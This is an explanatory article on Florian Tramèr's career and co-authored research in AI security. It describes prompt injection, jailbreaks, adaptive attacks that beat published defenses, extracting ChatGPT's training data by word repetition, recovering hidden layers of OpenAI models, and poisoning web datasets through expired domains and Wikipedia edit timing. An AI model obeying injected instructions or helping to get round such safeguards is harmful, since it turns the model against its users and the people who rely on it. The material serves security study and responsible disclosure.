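# Florian Tramèr's talks and interviews on AI security in the era of large language models

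## Who Tramèr is and what record his talks and interviews leave

Florian Tramèr is a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, a Swiss technical university, who attacks machine learning systems to find out how secure they are. His field, adversarial machine learning, studies what happens when someone tries to make a system fail, whereas ordinary testing measures how often it fails on typical inputs. In recent years he has focused much of his attention on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text of their own. He has set out his views on them in papers, talks, podcasts, press interviews and posts. Outside the papers he can speak for himself alone, whereas only one of the 68 conference papers on his CV has no co-author.

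### Career and interests

Tramèr came to machine learning from cryptography. As a student at EPFL, he worked with the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay, and one of his first papers was about mathematical problems that some encryption schemes rely on. He did his doctorate at Stanford from 2016 to 2021 under Dan Boneh, another cryptographer, with a thesis called *Measuring and Enhancing the Security of Machine Learning*. After a year as visiting faculty at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, he became an assistant professor at ETH in 2022, where he leads the SPY (Secure and Private AI) Lab. The lab says it usually designs attacks that probe how a system performs in the worst case, to understand the system and make it safer.

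He has also had a commercial stake in the subject. In 2024 he co-founded Invariant Labs, a company that came out of ETH. It built tools for developers to observe, audit and secure AI agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). (An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading mail, browsing or running code.) On June 24, 2025, the software security firm Snyk (2025) announced that it had acquired Invariant Labs for an undisclosed price. Tramèr's CV, which includes papers from 2026, still lists co-founder and academic advisor of Invariant Labs as a current position, so it is unclear from the CV what tie, if any, he kept after the sale.

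For 2024 alone, Tramèr also lists grants from Schmidt Sciences, FAR AI, the AI Safety Fund, Open Philanthropy, Lightspeed and Foresight, and research awards from Google and Amazon. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Florian Tramèr*, its grant is for designing guardrails against prompt injection, an attack on AI systems explained below, and a programming framework to standardize them. Because he co-founded a firm that sold protection for agents, he has a reason to stress how unprotected agents are, and perhaps also to think well of the kind of protection the firm sold. None of this makes his arguments wrong, but it is relevant when he speaks about agents.

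He shares at least part of the safety funders' concern. In the Future of Life Institute's undated profile, *Florian Tramer*, he writes that he cares about existential risk from AI because systems can gain abilities suddenly and go from nearly useless to widely deployed in a very short time. Since that makes the next few years hard to predict, he wants people to look for such threats before they fully appear, and he adds that the research can already be useful for today's systems. He is also a mentor in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Its profile, *Florian Tramèr*, describes his aim more modestly as mitigating "long-term threats to the safety and privacy of users".

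### Who attacks whom

Security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections have different threat models, mainly in who attacks whom, though all three work by feeding a model a carefully made input and people often group them together.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. A harmless case from Tramèr's own work involves ad blockers, some of which use machine learning to recognize ads by their looks, as a person would. The attacker is a website or advertiser who alters an ad slightly so that the blocker misses it but a reader still sees an ad. The victim is the person who installed the blocker. Tramèr and four co-authors published a paper on this in 2019. Stanford's lecture slides *AI security* present the ad blocker as an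 example of the hardest setting for machine learning, because the model ships in every browser, where anyone can study it, and has to decide fast.

The same slides contain a compact statement of the contest. Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, and ‖x′ − x‖ for the distance between two inputs. The attacker may move the input by less than some budget B, and looks for the x′ that does the most damage:

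maximize ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < B.

The defender must keep the damage below some tolerance b:

for all x and x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < B, ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ < b.

The words "for all" mean that the defender has to be right about every x′ within the budget, while the attacker needs only one that works. A defense can therefore pass a thousand tests and still be worthless because the tests missed the input that breaks it. This is why researchers use adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the particular defense they want to beat.

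A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker, and the developer's rules are the target. The refused content need not be dangerous. To accompany a paper on jailbreaks, the SPY Lab released versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 with names ending in "refuse_math" and "refuse_biology". If a model is trained to refuse mathematics and a pupil still gets it to solve an equation, that is a jailbreak, even though it harms nobody.

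With prompt injection, the user becomes the victim. A third party hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to turn the model against its user. Suppose someone asks an assistant to compare five restaurants, and the owner of one has hidden a line in its web page telling any AI system to rank that restaurant first. The user gets bad advice after an ordinary request, even though the owner never had access to the assistant. If the assistant can only write text, the harm is limited to a bad choice of restaurant, but an attacker can do much more through an agent that can also read the user's email or spend the user's money.

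Tramèr works mostly on attacks, in which someone constructs an input to get a specific result from an AI system. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, separates these from the bad behavior that systems show when nobody is trying to cause it. It is hard to say how much the older research on adversarial examples teaches about attacks on chatbots. Tramèr's group, SPY Lab, took up this question early, in a June 2023 blog post on how the attacks in that literature differed in goals and techniques from those people were using against chatbots.

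Some attacks involve a model's training data. In training data extraction, an attacker gets a model to reproduce text or images it was trained on, such as somebody's phone number. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the training data to make the model misbehave. Extraction harms the people whose data went into the model, and poisoning can harm anyone who later relies on it.

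The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two ways of counting can give very different numbers. An attacker who makes ten attempts on each of ten cases, and succeeds exactly once on each case, has a success rate of 10% by attempts and 100% by cases. Responsible disclosure means telling the people who can fix a flaw about it, and giving them time to fix it, before publishing it.

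### The main appearances and their dates

Tramèr's CV has a long list of invited talks, which gives the year of each but ends in 2024 and leaves out podcasts. Later talks have to be found through conference programs and his home page, which links to a selection of recordings without giving their dates. One of the podcasts he appeared on is Zero Knowledge, a show about cryptography and blockchains. The hosts, Anna and Tarun, asked him about his earlier attacks on privacy-preserving cryptocurrencies and why the security of machine learning would matter more as companies deployed models.

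The table lists the date of each talk or conversation separately from its release date, because a video can go online months after the event. By then, a company may have patched or replaced the model discussed.

| Appearance | Title or subject | Held or recorded | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Knowledge, episode 246 | Attacks on private blockchains; adversarial machine learning | Spring 2022 or later | 2022 |
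| MLSecOps podcast | Interview on machine learning security | Unknown | 2023 (unconfirmed) |
| EPFL Applied Machine Learning Days | "Un-aligning Large Language Models" | 2024 | Recording online, date unknown |
| Keynote at FORC, a symposium on responsible computing | "Stealing a Generative AI's Secrets (Responsibly)" | 2024 | No recording on his home page |
| Inaugural lecture, ETH Zürich | "Making Machine Learning FAIL" | 2022 or later | Recording online, date unknown |
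| Machine Learning Street Talk, with Yannic Kilcher and Tim Scarfe | "Adversarial Examples" | Unknown | Date unknown |
| Machine Learning Street Talk, with Yannic Kilcher | "The Weird ChatGPT Hack That Leaked Training Data" | Late 2023 or later | Date unknown |
| IRISA 50th anniversary | "Cybersecurity in the Age of LLMs" | Probably 2025 | Recording online, date unknown |
| Real World AI Security conference, Stanford, keynote | "The Security Turing Test" | June 23, 2026 | No confirmed recording |

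Some of these dates are inferences. The notes to the Zero Knowledge episode link to an alert about the March 2022 theft from the Ronin blockchain bridge, so the conversation cannot have taken place much before that spring. The inaugural lecture must have come after his appointment at ETH. The Street Talk episode about ChatGPT discusses a result that he and his co-authors made public in late 2023.

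Tramèr's talk at IRISA, a French computer science institute, is dated by the institute's 50th anniversary celebration. In Inria Alumni's announcement *Keynotes IRISA on computer architecture* (May 2025), André Seznec writes that IRISA began 50 years earlier, and CNRS's *50 ans de l'IRISA* (May 2025) marks the same anniversary. These sources don't establish the exact day of Tramèr's talk.

Tramèr reused titles, which makes recordings of his talks even harder to date. In 2021 he gave a talk with the same title as his thesis at eleven universities, institutes and companies, so a recording with that title could come from any of them, and he may have changed the content between them. He also reused the title of his FORC keynote for a talk at New York University the same year.

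### What each kind of record can show

A full recording or transcript is the best evidence of what Tramèr thinks, because it preserves his reasons and hedges along with the claim. But it reflects only what he thought at the time, and a remark about what ChatGPT would do in 2023 is of little use for understanding the models of late 2026.

An abstract shows what a speaker planned to argue. In the abstract for the version of the 2021 talk he gave at EPFL on February 1, *Measuring and Enhancing the Security of Machine Learning*, Tramèr (2021) promised new attacks that expose critical weaknesses in machine learning and new defenses against the threats they reveal. He therefore presented himself as someone who builds defenses as well as breaking them, but the abstract isn't enough to quote him on how well any particular defense works.

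Titles alone give much less information about his views. In 2021 he gave a talk called "Does Adversarial Machine Learning Research Matter?", but the question doesn't show how he answered it. The title of a 2022 talk, "Why you should treat your ML defense like a theorem", gives his conclusion but not his argument. The Stanford keynote, "The Security Turing Test", matters most because it is the most recent appearance in the table. The program by Stanford Security Lab (2026) gives the title, speaker and 1:30 p.m. starting time, but no abstract. There is a video mark next to the title, but almost every item on the program has one, even the open session of lightning talks, so the mark does not prove that a recording exists. The Turing test is an old proposal for judging whether a machine can pass as human in conversation, but the keynote's title doesn't explain what a security version might be,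 so it cannot count as evidence for any view of his.

Press quotations have the opposite weakness. The words are usually his, but a journalist picked a sentence or two from a longer conversation and often left out his reasons. Coverage of a paper may also include no statement from him. His CV lists selected press coverage from 2016 to 2024, including a 2023 *Business Insider* article whose headline credits "Google researchers" with getting ChatGPT to reveal its training data. The paper it covers has ten authors, including Tramèr, of ETH.

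Papers are also hard to use as a record of Tramèr's own views, because a claim signed by ten people is a joint claim. The order of the names can mislead too, since on several of his papers it is alphabetical or reverse alphabetical. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper on breaking defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, has fourteen authors, with Tramèr last, and his co-author Milad Nasr presented it at the Stanford conference. The paper is good evidence of what Tramèr has put his name to, but a talk or an interview is better evidence of what he himself concludes from it.

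Social media posts are short and carry exact dates, but a feed mixes a person's own words with other people's. Around December 2024, Tramèr reposted two posts on his Bluesky account, floriantramer (2024), about one of his own papers, which attacks a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. In one, a developer of the defense said the paper was fatally flawed because a coding error had led the attackers to change images by 20 times the standard limit of 8 out of 255 brightness steps. In the other, someone from the paper's side apologized for the mistake but said the conclusions did not change drastically, because the defended model would still withstand attack on at most about 15% of the images in CIFAR, a standard test set. The two writers disagree about how much the error matters, so Tramèr can hardly have endorsed both posts in full. Reposting them let his followers see the criticism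 alongside the reply, but neither post is his own account of the error.

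## Controlled tests of defenses: why he says the lessons of adversarial examples carry over to language models

Tramèr's main lesson about defenses, that one counts only if it survives an adaptive attack, predates today's chatbots. In the abstract for his 2021 talk at the University of Waterloo, he said he would show that many proposed defenses are ineffective and cannot protect models in openly hostile settings, such as content moderation on the web. In the abstract for a July 2022 online seminar, he wrote that building a defense against adversarial examples is easy, but "Building one that works is the hard part!" The research group PRALab lists that talk as "Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Examples Defenses". His CV shows one talk in the series that year, "Why you should treat your ML defense like a theorem" (a single counterexample disproves either), so the two are probably the same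 talk.

His one conference paper without co-authors, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022), applies this way of thinking to detectors, which try to reject manipulated images instead of labeling them correctly. It proves that the two tasks are almost equivalent if computing time doesn't matter, even though rejecting sounds easier. If a detector accepts clean images and correctly labels every image it accepts within a distance ε of them, it can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2. The classifier searches everything within ε/2 of a suspicious image for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search must succeed because the clean original is within range, and the label must be right because any image found is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original.

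Nobody could run such a search in practice, but Tramèr used the argument to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. This casts doubt on the claims but doesn't refute them, since such a robust but slow classifier might exist.

He and three colleagues also developed a test for the attacks that researchers use to evaluate defenses. The tester retrains the defended model's last layer so that every test image has a nearby image that the model labels differently. These nearby images are certain to exist, so an attack that works should find them. If it misses them, it is too weak, and its failure against the original model doesn't show that the defense works.

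### A defense, a faulty attack and a corrected one

The dispute over Ensemble Everything Everywhere shows how much a result can depend on the attack used to test a defense. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed this defense in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. It gives a model noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of the model's layers. They claimed a robust accuracy (the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack) of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Another reason for optimism was that when they started from a plain gray image and changed it until the model classified it as a particular object, people could recognize the object too.

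On November 25, 2024, Tramèr wrote on Bluesky that people had got excited about this defense but that it was not robust. He and three co-authors had reported reducing its accuracy to nearly zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes failing to reproduce the attack and then finding the reason in its code. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and should have kept the image within 8/255 of the original throughout, but the code measured each round's distance from the previous round's output, so the changes added up. Fort measured a total change of about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and twenty rounds could reach 160/255. Changes that large can obscure the image, so a wrong label is weak evidence that the defense fails.

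Jie Zhang, the first author of the attack paper, confirmed the error by email on December 10. The two Bluesky posts followed two days later. In the first, Fort complained and asked what to do now that people were already quoting the paper on OpenReview, a site for reviewing conference papers. Tramèr himself apologized nine minutes later. His feed marks the apology as a repost, but Fort's note quotes its opening words under Tramèr's name.

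The corrected test supported Tramèr's reply that the defense was still weak, at most about 15% robust. For *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues worked with researchers who had tested the defense separately, and trained it with Fort's published code. AutoAttack, a standard attack, left robust accuracy at 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The team then adapted its attack to the defense. The step that combines the layers' predictions made it hard to tell which way to change an image, so they replaced it with a simple average, attacked that easier model and used the resulting images against the full defense. They also averaged over the defense's random noise and ran the attack longer. Accuracy fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, measured on 100 test images from each. The test described above also showed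 that the defense's original evaluation was too weak, since it found only 60% of the images that were certain to exist.

Fort still disputes how weak the defense is. He measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 with a larger version of the model. This does not contradict the corrected figures, because the models differ. He also questions what should count as a successful attack. At a lecture in Lausanne, most of the audience saw a road in an altered picture of a house, as the model did. That is a fair point about the 8/255 limit, but the demonstration used only two images and a short list of possible answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that only some of their own alterations were meaningful to people.

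The defense was therefore much weaker than its inventors had claimed, but somewhat stronger than Tramèr's group first reported. Zhang and colleagues thanked Fort for finding the bug and concluded that attacks need rigorous testing too. They saved the altered images from the corrected attack and checked them with a separate program.

### What changes with language models

Specialists can make such a mistake even on images, where the limit is a number and the answer is right or wrong. Language models leave far more room for error. Tramèr may have made this connection in his inaugural lecture or in "Un-aligning Large Language Models" (2024), but the titles alone don't show it. The clearest statement is in a position paper from February 2025, on which he is the last of four authors. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues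 that the field's problems have become less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate, and warns that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress.

Machine unlearning illustrates the trouble with definitions. It used to mean removing the influence of one training example, so that the model would be indistinguishable from one that had never seen it. Researchers could state that goal exactly, and they found exact solutions. Now they want to remove a whole subject, such as knowledge about bioweapons, while keeping the biology around it, and nobody can say precisely where one ends and the other begins. Claims of removal are also hard to trust without adaptive tests. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which Tramèr co-wrote, showed that jailbreaks previously reported as ineffective against unlearning worked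 when applied more carefully. Adaptive methods recovered most of the abilities that were supposed to be gone.

Jailbreaks are harder to defend against than adversarial images. With an image, a program can calculate how to change each pixel to increase the model's error, then make those changes in small steps. Defenders can run the same program during training to teach the model to resist the attacks it finds. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because each word is either kept or replaced, and Rando and colleagues describe automated search over text as close to random. The strongest attacks often come from people who try role-play, persuasion or long conversations. This hurts defenders most, because they can't generate the strongest attacks automatically and so train mainly against known ones.

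The paper's case study of data poisoning is perhaps its most concrete example of why evaluation is difficult. To measure the effect of planted material, researchers would train one model with it and one without it, but a single training run of a large language model can cost millions of dollars. Even cheap experiments are hard to grade. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and an attack can fool the judge as well. A defense that used the same judge to block answers would automatically get a perfect score.

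Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the field is struggling only because it has finally moved from toy problems to real ones. They don't really deny this, but they advise researchers to say whether they are showing that a deployed system can cause harm or studying a narrow formal problem where progress is measurable. They consider the first worthwhile even when "harm" has no exact definition. They also address the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples because a language model must never explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier must still recognize cats. They answer that "never" is hard to define and test, because a user can break a dangerous request into innocent-looking questions.

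Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote both the position paper and the attack on Fort's defense, shares Tramèr's pessimism. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he told alignment researchers to treat his field as "a cautionary tale".

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

The position paper argues from examples that could be unrepresentative. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published a larger test, *The Attacker Moves Second*, of 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Many had tested against a fixed list of old attacks, or had run a general attack program without adjusting it to the defense. The team instead chose, for each defense, the method they thought most likely to beat it. Their automated attacks repeatedly propose inputs, score how close each comes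 to the goal, and use the best to propose better ones.

| Kind of defense | Defense | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
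| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76% to 95% |

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often against the same defenses. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a success rate of 2%, and fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Attacks on MELON worked better when they were designed with knowledge of the defense. MELON runs an AI agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and if the agent takes the same action again, MELON attributes that action to hidden instructions. Attacks that didn't account for this check succeeded 76% of the time, and attacks designed with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time.

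According to the paper's contribution statement, Tramèr and two co-authors proposed adding human attackers. More than 500 people took part in an online competition. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants collectively succeeded in 100%. This shows that a defense can pass a strong automated test and still fail, though not that a typical person beats the program. With images, by contrast, simple programs found attacks far better than people could.

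Nasr and colleagues therefore see jailbreaks and prompt injections as the same kind of problem as adversarial examples, but think that testing defenses against them is more like ordinary computer security, where experts write an attack for each target. On this view, the lesson from adversarial examples carries over better than the tools used to study them. If they are right, a language model defense needs more evidence than an image defense did, because no standard program can replace a determined expert.

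The percentages cannot be used to rank the defenses because each defense had its own test. Some attackers also had help that an outsider might lack, such as the confidence score of the filter they were trying to pass, and all could use a great deal of computing power. Nasr and colleagues defend this as normal in security, where researchers assume that the attacker knows the design, and argue that a defense is not secure if a day on a cluster of commodity hardware can break it. That is a reasonable way to judge whether a defense can be broken, but it does not show how much effort an attack takes, which is what matters to developers who rely on several safeguards.

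### Repeated attempts and layers of protection

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows why an impressive blocking rate may not be enough. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that it stops 100 attempts in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attacker sends the same message 100 times, the filter will probably treat every copy alike, so 63% is too high. If the attacker learns from each refusal and improves the next attempt, as in an adaptive attack, 63% is too low.

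The same arithmetic also supports layering defenses. If a second filter stops 99% of whatever passes the first, only one attempt in 10,000 gets through both. The chance of a success in 100 attempts falls to about 1%, and the attacker needs about 10,000 attempts to get back to a 63% chance. That takes longer and gives the developer more chances to notice and close the account. But the gain depends on the filters making different mistakes. If both were trained on similar examples, an input that fools one may well fool the other.

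Tramèr's co-authored work gives mixed evidence on whether combining safeguards helps. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeeded against several safeguards combined, and that stacking filters does not solve the underlying problem. They still call filters useful because they stop some unsophisticated attackers. Rando and colleagues accept that complex systems of safeguards have clearly protected users from harmful content. But they object that complexity and secrecy keep outsiders from testing such systems properly, so nobody can tell how they would hold up against a serious attacker. They think progress in the average case may be real, but they see very little in the worst case.

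A company worried about casual misuse can reasonably care most about the average case. Raff, Benaroch and Farris go further in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They argue that making a model robust reduces its accuracy and may be unnecessary if other design choices reduce the risk. Their argument is compatible with much of what Tramèr says, and he has worked on defenses built into an agent's design. But the adaptive tests are evidence against a developer's claim that a low success rate for old attacks means protection against new ones.

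### How useful jailbroken answers are

Another objection comes from Tramèr's own group. A jailbreak may get an answer out of a model without getting a good one, so a high success rate can overstate the danger. Checking this on bomb instructions would take an expert, and there would be nothing to compare them with. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and then jailbreaking them. Their measure is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

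jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / original accuracy.

They tried eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions, and the tax reached 92%. One of the jailbreaks, PAIR, uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request. Under PAIR, a version of Llama 3.1 that normally solves 94% of a set of school math problems lost 91% of its accuracy, which would leave it solving only about 8%. The refusal training did not cause the loss, since a simple instruction canceling the refusal restored full accuracy. The tax was no lower for larger models and not consistently higher for harder problems.

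To test a model's real safety training, the team reworded math problems to mention things like bombs, and compared the model's answers with its answers to similar problems about unicorns. Two jailbreaks got Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer over 99% of the time, but across the jailbreaks tested, accuracy fell by up to 26%.

An answer from a jailbroken model is therefore weaker evidence that the attacker got what they wanted, but this offers defenders little security. The loss of accuracy had no clear relation to how often a jailbreak worked, so an attacker can look for one that works often and barely reduces accuracy. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced accuracy very little, although in one biology test it worked less than 20% of the time. Retraining the model to stop refusing also preserved most of its ability, which matters for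 models that anyone can download and modify.

The tax also doesn't explain away most of the results on the 12 defenses, because only two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, where the attacker usually wants the model to take a particular action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and how well the model reasons while doing so matters little.

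## Demonstrations on deployed systems: what he argues about disclosing flaws

When Tramèr and his co-authors attack a product that millions of people use, rather than a defense that exists only in a research paper, they also have to decide whom to tell, how long to wait and how much to publish. He took up these decisions in a 2024 talk. In the abstract for the version he gave at New York University on April 12, *Stealing a Generative AI's Secrets (Responsibly)*, he wrote that AI companies keep most details of their models secret and that he would show how his team had worked some of them out. He promised to end with responsible disclosure and how to improve it. The abstract doesn't list the improvements, so the best evidence of his views is how he and his co-authors handled four cases and the reasons they gave in their joint papers.

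### Training data from ChatGPT

The result behind Tramèr's Machine Learning Street Talk episode on ChatGPT comes from a joint paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023). The researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 different passages of its training data for $200 in fees. They asked it to repeat a single word forever, and after a few hundred repetitions it began producing other text, some of it copied from the web. The longest reproduced passage was over 4,000 characters. About 17% of the outputs they checked for personal information contained memorized personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

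OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the team needed another way to tell which outputs were copied from it. They collected nine terabytes of public web text and counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row exactly matched text in that collection. This threshold was cautious, since news articles written after the web text was collected shared no more than 25 tokens in a row with it, apart from direct quotations. The method also missed many memorized passages. When the team searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, but only 70 were in their own collection.

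Under ordinary prompts, ChatGPT had looked more private than any other model the team studied, with only 0.02% of its output copied. A common test for memorization gives a model the start of a passage and checks whether it continues correctly. On this test, ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of the 1,000 longest passages the team had extracted, although it had produced all of them under attack. A related OpenAI model not trained for conversation completed 75%. The chat training had therefore hidden the memorized text without removing it. The team concluded that companies should test the underlying model as well as the finished product.

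They also distinguish a vulnerability, a flaw that somebody could attack, from an exploit, a particular way of attacking it. Asking the model to repeat a word was the exploit, and OpenAI could stop it with a filter or by training the model to refuse such requests. The vulnerability was that the model had memorized its training data and could stop behaving like a chatbot, which a different prompt might also exploit. The distinction comes from software security. If a website lets visitors slip database commands into a form, a filter for one known command stops one attack, but others will work until someone rewrites the code behind the form.

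Milad Nasr noticed the odd behavior on July 11, 2023, and by July 31 the team had matched the output to public training data. They sent OpenAI a draft on August 30 and published on November 28, after the 90-day wait customary in software security. They also informed the developers of the other models in the study. In early August, several other people found the same trick and discussed it publicly without realizing that the strange text was training data. This is a good argument against waiting much longer than 90 days, since someone else could have made the connection at any time.

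Nasr and colleagues thanked OpenAI for working with them on mitigation and judged it safe to publish. But while 90 days is a sensible period for fixing faulty code, nobody knew how to remove memorized text from a language model in that time. Prevention was also difficult, since removing duplicates from the training data, a standard precaution, had only slightly reduced the amount of text they could extract from another family of models. They therefore addressed their main warning to everyone who builds such systems, saying that developers should not train and deploy language models for privacy-sensitive uses without extreme safeguards.

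### Hidden parts of production models

An attacker can also try to copy the model itself. Tramèr worked on this problem long before ChatGPT. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), which he co-wrote, describes attacks on two companies, BigML and Amazon, that offered machine learning as an online service. The services returned a confidence score with each prediction, and for simple models each score amounts to an equation. Suppose a model uses two facts about a customer, x₁ and x₂, to predict the probability p that the customer will buy something:

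ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

The attacker chooses x₁ and x₂ and sees p, so three well-chosen queries are enough to find the three unknowns, w₁, w₂ and b. Hiding the scores made the attacks less effective but did not stop them, because an attacker could still train a copy on the predictions alone. USENIX, the association whose security conference published the paper, gave it a Test of Time Award in 2026.

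Large language models are far too complicated to copy this way, but their scores still reveal part of the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models and the hidden width of three more. The hidden width is the length of the list of numbers a model computes internally before it chooses the next token. The last layer turns that list into a much longer one, with a score for every token in the vocabulary.

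A toy model with four tokens and a hidden width of 2 shows why the scores reveal the width. Say its last layer always mixes the same two lists, (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1), in amounts that depend on the prompt. Three prompts might produce these scores:

- first prompt: (1, 1, 2, 1)
- second prompt: (2, 1, 3, 3)
- third prompt: (1, 3, 4, −1)

The third list equals five times the first minus twice the second, so it adds nothing new. Every later list can also be built from the first two, however many prompts the attacker tries. The number of lists that cannot be built from the others, called the rank, stops growing at 2, which is the hidden width. With a real model, the attacker collects a few thousand lists and looks for the point where new ones stop adding anything beyond rounding errors. On five of six open models whose width was already known, this method was off by at most one. For the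 sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the official 768, and a closer look showed that the model really used only 757 dimensions.

Companies did not show customers the full list of scores. OpenAI showed the top five, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and the team could reconstruct the rest by combining the two features.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
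|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. But the width gives a clue to a model's total size, which OpenAI had chosen to keep secret. The researchers also knew of no earlier case in which anyone had extracted precise information about a deployed model of this kind.

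They handled this case more cautiously than the ChatGPT attack. They asked OpenAI for permission before extracting anything, checked their results with the company and then deleted the data. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the width of the GPT-3.5 models, and they chose not to copy those models' last layers. They also told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that might be vulnerable to a variant of the attack. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, which may have made cooperation easier than an outside researcher could expect.

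The flaw was also easier to deal with than memorization, because a company could change what customers see without retraining the model. The attack was about ten times cheaper when customers could view scores and adjust them in the same request, so one remedy is to forbid that combination. However, customers use these features for legitimate purposes, and slower versions of the attack work without any visible scores. Forbidding the combination alone therefore makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, which may be enough when an attacker can steal only one layer.

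*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* argues for publishing on the grounds that the flaw exists whether or not anyone reports it. Another group had found it at about the same time, so malicious people could probably find it too. In a blog post with the same title, the team wrote that they had first discovered the method in 2020, about four years before they demonstrated it on commercial models. This gives some support to the view that silence alone doesn't make a system safe.

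### Poisoned training data from the web

Tramèr was the guest on The MLSecOps Podcast's *Just How Practical Are Data Poisoning Attacks?*, but the episode's description does not give his answer. He and eight co-authors answer the question in the title of their paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). They point out that hundreds of earlier papers had assumed an attacker who could already change the training data, and they ask whether anyone really could.

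Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the pictures themselves would be expensive and raise privacy and copyright problems. People who want to train a model download the pictures later, sometimes after several years. By then some website owners have let their domain names expire, and anyone can buy an expired name and put a different picture at the old address. In 2023, someone could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million images, for $60.

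Far fewer images can do damage. The team trained a model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images in their own copy, and succeeded 60% of the time in making it mislabel a picture of their choice. In a second test, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen picture as unsuitable over 90% of the time. These attacks would cost more than $60, because the attacker cannot change the captions and must find images whose captions already suit the attack. The team budgeted $1,000 for the domains.

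To find out whether people still downloaded the old lists, they bought some of the expired domains and counted visitors. They recorded over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but answered every image request with an ordinary "not found" error. They also searched two datasets for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none. "Practical" here means that the attack is cheap and feasible, not that attackers were already using it.

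Wikipedia was vulnerable for a different reason. Developers train on copies that its operator makes twice a month, working through the articles in a predictable order. A vandal who edits an article just before its turn gets the change into the copy, even if a volunteer removes it from the website an hour later. The team estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, though they expected bans and limits on editing to reduce the figure. They based the estimate on past records and made no edits, because they thought vandalizing articles for an experiment would be unethical.

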